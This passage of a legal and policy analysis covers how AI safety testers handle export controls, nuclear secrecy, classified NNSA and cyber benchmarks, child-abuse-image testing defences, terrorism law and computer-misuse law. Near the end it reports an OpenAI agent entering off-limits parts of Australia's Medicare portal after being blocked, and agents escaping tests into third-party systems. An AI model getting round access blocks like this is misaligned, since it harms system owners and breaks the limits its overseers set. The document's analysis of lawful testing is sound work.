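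The email to Singapore probably needs two licences, one from Britain and one from BIS. Sending it through Paris does not help, because the French colleague would need a French licence to forward it in place of the British one, and the American requirement would still apply. When applying for an individual licence, the contractor would also have to tell the British authorities who the end user is. If it already planned to send the transcript on to Singapore, it could not honestly name only the recipient in Paris.

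Flying the Singaporean colleague to London would probably remove the need for the British licence but not the American one. The contractor's quickest option is to remove the method and send her the scores with a general description of what went wrong. If she must judge the method itself, the contractor should apply for both licences before the test starts. If the transcript had come from a French model with no American input, the British licence would probably have been enough.

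### Who gains from moving

London and Paris are clearly easier places for a mixed-nationality team to test a non-American model in one room. The team can include the Singaporean from the first day, and she can ask follow-up questions without a lawyer screening each answer.

A team spread over several countries gains less, because every controlled transcript that leaves Britain or the EU needs some form of authorisation. The Canadian biologist also gains little, since most listed pathogen know-how is already open to him in San Francisco. Japan may suit foreign specialists who have settled there and have no close ties to a foreign government or employer. Australia offers the least relief from nationality checks, but its arrangement with Britain and the United States could make it reasonable for a team from those three countries.

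Sanders (2024), in *Australia’s defense export control regime and critical technologies*, recalls that a 2018 review found Australia's rules inadequate for technologies such as AI. Sanders argues that control lists go out of date quickly, and cites a system for identifying pastries that somebody adapted within twelve months to detect cancer cells. This is a good argument about models, whose uses are hard to predict, but it matters less for the contractor's transcript, because a method for producing a listed pathogen falls under the list whether a person or a model wrote it.

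It is harder to identify the exporter when a model gives an answer that nobody expected. Under the British and EU definitions, the exporter of electronic know-how is whoever "decides" to transmit it or make it available. A French developer that gives a tester in Singapore an account has decided to give her access to the model, but it has not obviously decided to send her a method for producing a pathogen. The definitions leave unclear whether the decision to give access is enough to make the developer the exporter of that method. Until an authority or court settles this, the developer should assume that it is the exporter and ask its national licensing authority before opening the account.

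## Running nuclear and classified tests

A developer can hire a private firm to test whether its model helps with biological weapons, but for nuclear weapons it usually needs a government. Governments keep the correct answers secret, so a private tester often cannot tell a working weapon design from a plausible mistake. American law can also treat a model's answer as secret even if no official has ever seen it.

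### Restricted Data

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; or the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or removed from the category.

Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it is secret without an official having to classify it. The definition applies no matter who produced the data. Read literally, it would cover a student's essay on reactors, but the government has declassified most information about civilian nuclear power.

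A secret detail that leaks onto a website legally remains Restricted Data until the Department of Energy declassifies it. The department generally tells staff with security clearances not to comment on whether such a detail is correct. An answer key built from public papers is therefore less safe for nuclear tests than for biology tests, where it is fairly safe under the export rules.

### When a model works it out from public sources

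If a model trained only on open literature combines several papers into a design feature that the government keeps secret, its output fits the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data. The Act has no exception for private work or for information drawn from public sources. In 2001, the Department of Energy applied this category to private work when it classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium developed by the Australian company Silex Systems.

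That example also complicates the idea of automatic secrecy. The department's regulations have long provided for a senior official to decide, in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. It is not obvious why anyone would need to decide this if the information were secret from the moment it was created. A developer could argue that its model's answer is not Restricted Data until an official makes that decision, but relying on that argument would be unwise.

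The criminal offences are narrower than the definition of Restricted Data. Disclosing it can bring life imprisonment if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to ten years if they have reason to believe the data will be used that way. A tester who sees a dangerous answer, stops and tells only the government has probably committed neither offence, but one who emails the answer to a physicist abroad to ask whether it would work is much more likely to have committed one.

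Several points remain open:

- Whether the First Amendment lets the government silence a private person who worked only from public sources. The government dropped its best-known attempt, *United States v. The Progressive*, before an appeal court ruled.
- Whether the developer "communicates" an answer that it did not foresee.
- Whether model weights are themselves Restricted Data if the model can produce some. If they are, the developer's own engineers could not lawfully work on the model without clearances. A court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

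No court appears to have decided any of these points for an AI model.

### How a cleared test works

In the best-documented case, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the American nuclear arsenal, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the model ran in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

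NNSA staff ran the tests, so the people who asked the questions also knew the secret answers. Anthropic did not disclose the findings. How much the company learned about particular answers is not public.

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic looked for something they could share. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to see it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

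Because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations and NNSA could not share classified information, they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated the prompts from NNSA's examples and ran them through the classifier, and NNSA checked the labels. They repeated this process to improve the results.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, the classifier would have missed about 11 of some 220 harmful prompts and correctly passed about 80 harmless ones.

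Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for judging false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a 9 per cent chance of flagging none of the 80. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East, which the company cleared by reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

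These figures describe only the filter. They don't measure whether Claude could help anyone build a weapon, which NNSA had spent a year testing.

Other developers can probably get similar tests. CAISI says its May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments, and that experts from across the government may take part.

### Nuclear know-how that is not secret

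A model's answer to a nuclear question can be unclassified and still require permission to share with a foreign national. The Department of Energy's regulation 10 CFR Part 810 controls American help with foreign nuclear activities, including reactors, nuclear fuel and the production of special nuclear material. Like the export rules for biology, it can apply to sharing know-how with a foreign national inside the United States. It exempts permanent residents and does not cover public information or the results of fundamental research.

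Part 810 gives a general authorisation to share much ordinary reactor know-how with recipients in listed countries, which include Canada and Britain. Singapore was not listed when the Department of Energy rewrote the list in 2015, but it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 2024, so a developer should check the current version.

A developer needs specific authorisation for enriching uranium and for reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel, whatever the country. The State Department must agree to each one, and the process can take many months. A Part 810 authorisation for unclassified know-how does not permit anyone to share Restricted Data.

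### British secrecy law

Britain has no general equivalent of "born secret" information. The Official Secrets Act 1989 mainly protects information that people hold through government work. Crown servants and government contractors commit an offence if they disclose defence information, or certain other kinds, without authority, though usually only if the disclosure is damaging. An outsider who receives such information through a leak or in confidence can also commit an offence by passing it on. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older Official Secrets Acts, which dealt with spying.

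The 1989 Act covers AISI's staff as Crown servants. The London contractor in the hypothetical case works for a private American company, so the Act will matter little to the contractor unless AISI hires it or gives it protected questions in confidence.

The Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001 is more likely to affect the contractor, because it applies regardless of where the information came from. Section 79 makes it an offence to disclose anything that might prejudice the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it. The maximum sentence is seven years. If a model uses public planning documents to identify a gap in a power station's defences, a tester who puts that answer in a widely shared folder without considering the risk could be reckless. Section 80 lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium-enrichment technology,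 which they did through regulations in 2004.

### The classified benchmark for hacking

The US government now also runs classified tests of hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) told the Treasury and two security agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. The process does not cover nuclear knowledge. It also sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models cross it.

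The order set a 60-day deadline of 1 August. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the government missed it, but its evidence is that nobody had publicly confirmed a framework by then. A White House official told Axios on 3 August that the voluntary framework, under which developers give the government early access, was complete on time (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The official did not mention whether the benchmark was ready, so it may have been late, and outsiders cannot check.

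Officials went through the framework with companies the next day. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During the government's review of up to 30 days, the framework would limit which employees could use a model and require high-security storage and detailed access logs. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September reports that companies could not photograph or scan the document at the August meeting, so some are relying on memory to follow it.

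The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). By 3 September, federal agencies were facing a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026).

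CAISI has no role of its own in the order. In June, the *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asked about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), citing two former officials, reported on 8 November that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Joining the framework is voluntary, but the NSA can label a model without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a company cannot see or contest the benchmark behind the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order provides for sharing assessments with developers only "as appropriate". A developer can ask whether its model is covered and will probably get at least a yes or no, but it has no right to know which tasks the model completed.

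### Is the secrecy worth it?

The case for secrecy is strong when AI tests cover nuclear weapons, because a good question can reveal which problem matters and a grade can reveal the solution. For example, marking one of three designs as correct shows the reader which one works. Uncleared specialists and nearly all foreign ones therefore have to stay out of the testing, even if some of them would notice things that the government's testers miss.

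Limited test results make it harder for the developer to fix the model. If NNSA told it only that the model had failed, the developer could block every nuclear question, which would also turn away students and engineers, or it could guess at a narrower fix and ask for another test. NNSA's list of warning signs was more useful to Anthropic and apparently did not require the agency to reveal its secrets. Other agencies should share similar lists.

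Secrecy is harder to justify for hacking tests. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. But she points out that developers without clearances may not learn their own models' results, and that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. Hiding the tasks also stops developers from training their models on them, but neither reason for secrecy requires hiding every score. AISI published detailed results from its Zero Energy exercise without teaching anyone how to carry out the attack.

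Mistakes are also harder to find when one agency does everything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This would add a useful second opinion at modest cost, although foreign experts would still be excluded.

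### Who leaves the room

In the hypothetical case, the answer depends on the subject. The table assumes that neither biologist has a US green card.

| Subject | Canadian biologist | Singaporean biologist | Developer's American staff without clearances | London contractor and AISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published reactor physics or nuclear medicine | Stays | Stays | Stay | Can take part |
| Unpublished, unclassified know-how about ordinary reactors | Can probably stay under the general authorisation | Leaves until the developer has checked the list or obtained authorisation | Stay | Can probably take part, after a check of each tester's nationality |
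| Weapon design, or unpublished methods for enrichment or reprocessing | Leaves | Leaves | Leave | Excluded, unless the two governments arrange it for cleared British officials |

For weapon design, the developer should ask NNSA, directly or through CAISI, to test the model in a secure facility rather than hold the session in its own office. A green card is enough for the biology sessions but not for this one, because access to Restricted Data generally requires a clearance, and clearances generally require US citizenship. Without a clearance, even the developer's chief executive could not attend. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear-weapons information under an agreement since 1958, but that agreement operates between the governments and gives the developer no right to bring in AISI.

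The hacking tests need a separate decision. If the developer joins the voluntary framework, it should ask whether AISI and the contractor may keep testing during the government's 30-day period. Axios could not determine whether a foreign government can be one of the "trusted partners" that get early access.

The developer also needs a rule for accidents, because a model may produce something about nuclear weapon design during a biology session. Whoever notices should stop the session without asking a follow-up question. Nobody should copy the answer, email it or ask a colleague whether it is right. The developer should restrict access to the transcript to as few people as possible, record who has already seen it, and have its lawyer contact the Department of Energy before anyone deletes anything.

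## Testing for illegal images and terrorist material

A tester who asks an image model for child sexual abuse material may commit a crime as soon as the model produces it. At least some people can usually read a dangerous answer about biology lawfully, but most countries prohibit making or keeping abuse images, with only narrow exceptions. Deleting an image afterwards does not undo the offence of making it. Instructions for terrorism raise a milder version of the problem. Britain can punish a person merely for possessing them, while the United States generally cannot.

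### Why British law exposed testers

The Protection of Children Act 1978 prohibits making an indecent photograph or "pseudo-photograph" of a child, with a maximum sentence of ten years. A pseudo-photograph is an image that looks like a photograph, including one made by a computer. British courts treat causing an image to appear on a computer as making it, if the person acts deliberately and knows that the result is likely to be an indecent image of a child. A tester who deliberately tests whether a model will produce such an image meets both conditions, even if the child does not exist.

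The older defences fit testing badly. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an abuse image, but not to making one. The 1978 Act excuses making an image when necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester could argue that her work prevents crime, but she would have to prove at trial that making the image was necessary, and few companies would ask an employee to take that chance. In November 2025, the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* acknowledged that the law either blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to "significant legal risk".

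Testing text models carries less risk. Possessing written advice on sexually abusing children is a separate offence, but a careful tester could probably use its legitimate-reason defence.

Testers who fine-tune models face an additional problem under the new Crime and Policing Act, which makes it an offence to possess, adapt or supply an AI model optimised to create child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. The UK Government's Home Office factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the offence targets offenders and will not criminalise AI developers. But a tester who fine-tunes a model to find out how easily an offender could adapt it may create a model that the offence prohibits.

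### The testing defence

Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Such testers could investigate whether somebody has built or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it that way. The defence can cover these offences, along with their Scottish and Northern Irish equivalents:

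- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children, possessing a model optimised to create them, and possessing written advice on abusing children
- possessing extreme pornography, including images of strangulation
- sharing an intimate image of someone without consent, or creating or requesting a fake one of an adult
- publishing obscene material and sending indecent messages over a public network.

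The power in the original bill was narrower and concerned image generators for child abuse. The government widened it to include advice on grooming, extreme pornography and intimate images, as the Home Office minister explained in a letter to another member of the House of Lords (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*).

The list has at least one gap, because it omits the same Act's new offence of possessing pornography that portrays sex with a child under 16. Ministers can add offences to the list by regulation, so they could close the gap without another Act.

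Ministers also choose the testers. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. Officials can qualify too, but government bodies are not automatically authorised, so AISI would presumably need its own authorisation. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on each authorisation.

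The Act leaves the conditions to the regulations or to ministers. AISI's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* says the conditions should prevent leaks of sensitive content, set clear limits on the testing and protect the researchers' wellbeing. Ministers could charge fees to recover their costs, and could suspend or withdraw an authorisation.

Regulations could make breaking a condition an offence, punishable only by a fine. More importantly, they will have to settle whether a tester who breaks a condition also loses the defence. If she does, keeping images for a week too long could expose her to prison for the underlying offence. The memorandum discusses fines for testers who are authorised "but non-compliant", which suggests the government wants a lighter penalty for at least some breaches.

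The developer could be liable along with its staff. Under section 250, in force since 29 June 2026, an organisation, including a foreign company, commits an offence if one of its senior managers commits it while acting within the scope of their authority. If the San Francisco developer's London-based head of safety ordered an unauthorised test there, the company could be guilty as well.

### A power without regulations

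The Act became law on 29 April 2026, and sections 111 and 112 came into force two months later. But those sections only give ministers the power to create a defence through regulations. Ministers must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their competence, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the draft regulations.

Ministers do not appear to have made any regulations by early December 2026. A London contractor who deliberately generated abuse images today would therefore be in much the same legal position as before the Act, even if they had applied for authorisation or had a letter of support from AISI.

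The case for getting on with the regulations is strong. IWF (2025) counted 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material from January to October 2025, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. A report can contain many images, so the amount of material did not necessarily double. The IWF also found that the most serious category grew from 2,621 to 3,086 items, and from 41 to 56 per cent of the total, which implies that the total fell from about 6,400 items to 5,500.

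The amount appears to have risen since. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* reports that IWF analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI images in the first half of 2026, against just over 4,500 in all of 2025. These counts don't show which models made the images. They also don't show how often a leading developer's model would make one on request, which only testing could establish.

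On 17 December 2025, AISI and the child-safety organisation Thorn published a safety protocol for developers and model-hosting platforms. According to Thorn (2025), it covers a model's whole life, from training and release to hosting and moderation. The protocol suggests designing models so that people cannot easily prompt or adapt them to create abuse material, and it recommends access controls, monitoring and procedures for responding to misuse. It also lists unsolved problems, such as reliably detecting abuse material in training data.

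The protocol is guidance, so it neither requires developers to test nor protects those that do. It is still useful before the regulations arrive, because much of what it recommends can be done without creating an illegal image.

### The United States

American federal law has no defence for testers. The main child pornography statute covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Another statute covers obscene images of child abuse, including drawings, whether or not the child exists.

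The Constitution gives some protection to wholly invented images. The Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on virtual child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which is partly why the later statute requires that the images be obscene. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, relying on an older decision about obscene material in the home. The government appealed.

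A developer would be unwise to rely on any of this, because the testing would take place in an office rather than a home, and a tester cannot know in advance whether a model trained on photographs will reproduce a real child's face.

Federal law provides a defence that can help with some accidents. It covers someone who possesses fewer than three images, promptly destroys them or reports them to law enforcement, and lets nobody else see them. The defence applies only to possession, so it would not excuse producing the images. It also would not cover a systematic test, since a useful test needs far more than two results.

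Arkansas criminal law has an exception for testing, but federal prosecutors can still charge conduct that a state permits. The exception also does not protect the San Francisco developer, because California has its own offences, which it extended to AI-generated images in January 2025.

Child-safety specialists have known about the problem for some time. *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, a presentation by Thorn's Rebecca Portnoff (2025), lists "legal ambiguity with red teaming for images/videos" among the difficulties of assessing models.

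Congress does not appear to have passed a remedy. A Senate bill introduced in 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, deals with screening training data for abuse images. It would help developers build safer models but would not authorise anyone to test what images a finished model can generate. Any bill the current Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

### What testers do instead

Most companies rely on what AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods". A developer can start with the training data. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* commits the company to removing abuse material from its training data and keeping depictions of children separate from adult sexual content.

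The developer can also test its safeguards with the image generator disconnected. The filter either blocks or passes each request, and no image can result either way. This also matters legally, because a person who asks a working model for an illegal image may have attempted an offence even if the request is refused.

This method shows whether the filter works but not what the model would generate without it. That limitation matters little for a model that runs only on the developer's servers, where users cannot remove the filter. It matters much more for a model with downloadable weights, because an offender can often remove the safeguards.

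Fake intimate images of adults are easier to test for. The British offence of creating one depends on the lack of consent, so a tester can use an invented adult or someone who has freely agreed, but neither option exists for images of children.

Some developers also ask the police for help. Stability AI says it works with law-enforcement agencies where possible to test its models legally and safely. Such cooperation probably makes prosecution less likely, but it is not a defence in itself, and an agency in one country cannot bind prosecutors in another.

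### Should testers have a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and within set rules. The argument for one here is that offenders already test models directly, while the people trying to stop them have to guess what the models will produce. Without a safe harbour, a developer that repairs a filter cannot check whether it now blocks the illegal material.

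A defence for anyone acting in good faith would invite offenders to claim to be researchers, and prosecutors would have to disprove the claim after the person had already made the images. Even honest testers could leak what they produce or create new images of real victims. Staff who have to look at the images could also suffer.

The British scheme avoids the first risk by requiring authorisation beforehand, so an offender without it gains nothing by claiming good intentions. Other countries should copy this, and should require testers to destroy the images quickly and keep only the scores. But a small list of approved organisations will exclude most independent researchers, including some who study the downloadable models that offenders prefer. Approved charities could test these models on the researchers' behalf, since anyone can download them without the developer's permission.

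A defence permits testing but does not require it. According to The Decoder's *UK plans pre-release AI testing to prevent child abuse imagery*, the children's charity NSPCC wants the tests to be mandatory. When an MP asked about this in January 2026, the AI minister ruled nothing out but made no commitment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A duty to test would make little sense until the regulations exist, because developers would have to break the law to comply with it.

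### The EU

A 2011 directive requires EU countries to punish producing or possessing child abuse images "without right". It also covers realistic images of children who do not exist. Its preamble lets countries allow defences for scientific and similar purposes, so whether a tester has a defence depends on national law. Germany, for example, exempts possession that serves only official or professional duties, or tasks agreed with a competent authority. A company probably cannot create such a duty for itself by deciding to run a test.

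The European Commission proposed a replacement directive in February 2024 that would more clearly cover AI-generated material and manuals for abusing children. It would also let countries authorise public-interest organisations that fight child abuse to handle the material, which would suit hotlines better than AI developers. The European Parliament's position, adopted in June 2025, would also criminalise AI systems made for such abuse.

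A developer should check how far the negotiations have got, but adoption of the directive would not by itself authorise the developer's testers. Each country must first write the new rules into national law, and until then the developer needs advice on the law of the country where it wants to test.

### Terrorist and weapons instructions

Britain's testing defence does not cover terrorist material, because its list of offences includes none on terrorism. Ministers can amend the list, but the memorandum presents that power as a way to keep up with changes in the law on prohibited images, so using it to cover bomb instructions would stretch its stated purpose.

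Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Since 2019, the offence has also covered viewing such information over the internet, so the London contractor could commit it by reading a transcript stored on a server in San Francisco, even if she saves nothing.

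A person can commit the offence without sympathising with terrorism. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the information must by its nature call for an explanation, which excludes things like railway timetables. A detailed method for producing a toxin calls for one, so the contractor's transcripts from the biology tests can also fall under section 58.

Using only public sources offers less protection under the Terrorism Act than under export law. Prosecutors have brought section 58 cases over manuals that anyone could find online, so the contractor could still need a reasonable excuse for having an answer key, even if export rules allow them to email it freely to Singapore.

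A person with a reasonable excuse commits no offence. The statute gives academic research and journalism as examples but does not limit the defence to them. Once the defendant produces enough evidence to raise the defence, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. A contractor who tests a model under a written agreement to help its developer make it safer should have a good excuse. A university team has a clearer one, because academic research is among the statute's examples. An employee who takes transcripts home out of curiosity may have no reasonable excuse.

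Prosecutors in England also need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions to bring a case, so a charge against a genuine tester seems unlikely. But a tester who relies on the defence would still have to explain herself to the police, perhaps after they have taken her laptop.

German law depends more on purpose. Section 91 of the Criminal Code punishes obtaining instructions for a serious violent attack on the state only if the person intends to commit one. It also restricts making such instructions available to others, with exceptions for research and similar purposes. A tester in Berlin who reads the transcript to measure the model does not intend to commit an attack, so she needs no special excuse for having it.

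The United States gives the widest protection. The First Amendment generally protects reading and keeping instructions for violence, and no general federal law prohibits possessing them, though prosecutors can use them as evidence that someone was planning an attack. This protection does not cover passing the instructions on with criminal intent, and it does not cover nuclear secrets.

Suppose the developer's model writes workable bomb instructions during a test. An employee in San Francisco can save and study the transcript without needing a defence, but her colleague in London needs a reasonable excuse as soon as he opens it.

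Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, takes the view that chatbots do not trigger the duties on illegal content in British internet regulation because a model has no criminal intention. Baroness Doocey cited his view in a Lords debate of November 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The same words from a human could trigger the duties. The new Act lets ministers change those duties for AI services, and requires a progress report by 31 December 2026 unless they have put draft regulations before Parliament by then. If they extend the duties to terrorist content, developers will have a stronger reason to test for it in Britain, but testers will still depend on the reasonable-excuse defence.

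### Which tests to run, and where

| Content | UK | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse | Crime to make or possess; the testing defence awaits regulations | Usually a federal crime; a defence for possessing fewer than three images if the person acts promptly | Crime to possess; exemption for official or professional duties, of uncertain use to a company |
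| Written advice on abusing children | Crime to possess without a legitimate reason | No general federal offence of possession; check state law | Crime to possess, with a similar exemption |
| Fake intimate images of a real adult, without consent | Crime to create or request; the testing defence awaits regulations | Federal crime to publish; check state law on creating them | Check separately before testing |
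| Terrorist or weapons instructions | Crime to possess or view without a reasonable excuse | Generally lawful to possess | Crime to obtain only with the intention of committing a serious attack |

In the hypothetical case, nobody in San Francisco or London should generate child abuse images. The developer should instead check its training data, test its filters with the generator disconnected, and follow the AISI and Thorn protocol. Its report should say plainly that it did not test the model directly.

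The developer could consider a direct test once Britain starts authorising testers, but the model would have to run in Britain. If an authorised tester in London queried a model on the developer's servers in California, the images would be created in California, where the British defence does not apply. The developer would therefore have to deal with the export rules and then send the weights to Britain. Its American staff would also need legal advice before helping to arrange the test.

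The developer should run tests involving terrorist and weapons instructions in San Francisco and keep the transcripts there. The contractor can receive scores and general descriptions. If the contractor has to read the answers, it should first record why it needs them, who may open them and when it will delete them. AISI should keep similar records. Under American criminal law, the two biologists can read such answers in San Francisco, subject to the export rules that apply to their nationalities, but neither should carry the answers through London on a laptop.

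The developer also needs a plan for an abuse image that appears by accident, for example while someone is testing an image model for something else. As with an accidental nuclear answer, the tester first stops, copies nothing, shows nobody and tells the developer's lawyer. But here the lawyer must quickly decide whether to destroy the image or report it to law enforcement, because the American defence depends on acting promptly.

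## Keeping cyber tests within computer-misuse law

A hacking test needs permission from the owner of every computer it touches. A developer may let an agent break into a simulated bank on its own servers, but entering a real bank's network without the bank's permission, even briefly, can be an offence. The law of the country where the bank's computer is located can apply, as well as the law of the place where the tester is.

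Independent researchers who test a model without the developer's consent risk losing their accounts and possibly being sued. Testers who have the developer's full consent still risk an agent leaving the test and entering a third party's system, as happened several times in 2026.

### Whose permission counts

Under the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, access is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control it or has consent from somebody who is. If a hospital's marketing manager agrees to a test of the hospital's network, the tester's access is therefore probably still unauthorised.

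Even a simulated network can involve several owners. The developer may own the simulation, while a cloud company owns the machines it runs on and a third party owns the public software library the agent downloads its tools from. Cloud companies often let customers attack the servers they rent, but not the equipment they share with other customers.

Permission to use a computer can also cover only part of it. Researchers and academics routinely use a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered non-public parts of the portal, though it was allowed to use only the public statistics. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent chose to "scale the fence" after the portal blocked its access to certain information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks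 Medicare web portal*.

The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), about a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate. The court held that people exceed their authorised access by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they are allowed to access.

### What four countries prohibit

The table covers the main offences that a hacking test could commit. The American ones come from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

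| | Conduct | What the person must intend or know | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: CFAA | Obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, or from a part that is off limits; causing damage | Intent to access; some damage offences also require intent or recklessness about the damage | Computers abroad, if their use affects US commerce or communications |
| UK: Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access to programs or data | Intent to get access, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | The person or the target computer is in the UK; UK nationals elsewhere, if the act is also a crime there |
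| Germany: Criminal Code, sections 202a–202c | Getting past protection to reach other people's data; intercepting private transmissions; making or obtaining passwords or tools for either | Intent, which includes accepting a known possibility | Somebody acts in Germany or the result occurs there; some acts abroad by or against Germans |
| Australia: Criminal Code, section 478.1 | Causing unauthorised access to data behind an access control, or changing such data | Intent to cause the access or change, and knowledge that it is unauthorised | The conduct or its result is in Australia; Australian citizens and companies anywhere |

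If someone leaves a server open to the internet by mistake, reading its files may not be an offence under the German or Australian provisions, which concern protected data. The British offence doesn't require the data to be protected, so a tester can commit it by reading files she knows she has no right to access.

The British offence also doesn't require the person to have a particular computer in mind, so a tester who tells an agent to break into whatever it can find cannot defend herself by saying she never chose the victim.

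A computer's location often matters more than its owner's. If a tester in San Francisco deliberately accesses a Frankfurt server belonging to a London bank, American law applies because of where she is, and German law probably applies because of where the server is. The British Act does not apply merely because the bank is British. Cloud companies spread data over several countries, so the tester may not know which countries' laws she is breaking.

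Germany's offence on hacking tools is less threatening to people who build hacking benchmarks than it looks. In 2009 the country's constitutional court read it narrowly, holding that it does not cover a program with both good and bad uses just because somebody could misuse it. An authorised tester is also not preparing a crime.

### Proposed defences for security researchers

Security professionals have complained for years that these laws treat them like criminals. The CyberUp Campaign, which wants to reform the British Act, lists Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, Hong Kong, Malta, Portugal and the United States as places that already protect them, according to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026).

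Legal protections for testers are limited. In the United States, the main one is a 2022 Justice Department policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not bind state prosecutors or prevent private lawsuits, and the department can withdraw it. In Germany, the justice ministry published a draft exemption in November 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it. The next government promised the reform again, so a tester there would need to check whether it is in force.

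Portugal's protection is more solid. Computer Weekly reports that its 2025 law allows for security work sometimes going ahead without explicit permission or reaching further than planned. Researchers must act only to find vulnerabilities, report them immediately and avoid harmful acts such as installing malware. They must also delete any data obtained within ten days of the fix.

Britain has promised to reform the Computer Misuse Act 1990 but does not appear to have enacted a defence. The King's Speech of May 2026 included changes to the Act in a National Security Bill, according to Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill*. A bill with a similar name followed on 9 June, but Mondaq's *The National Security (State Threats) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as concerning foreign-backed bodies and mentions no such reform. CyberUp wants a defence for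 people whose work does more good than harm, who minimise its risks, and who are honest and competent.

These defences would help a researcher who deliberately examines a company's website to warn the company, but they are poorly suited to cases where an agent escapes. Nobody at OpenAI was trying to improve Medicare's security, and OpenAI took almost three months to report what its agent had found there.

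### Testing a model without the developer's consent

A researcher who opens an ordinary account and tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon usually breaks the company's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) found that leading companies' terms prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or appeal.

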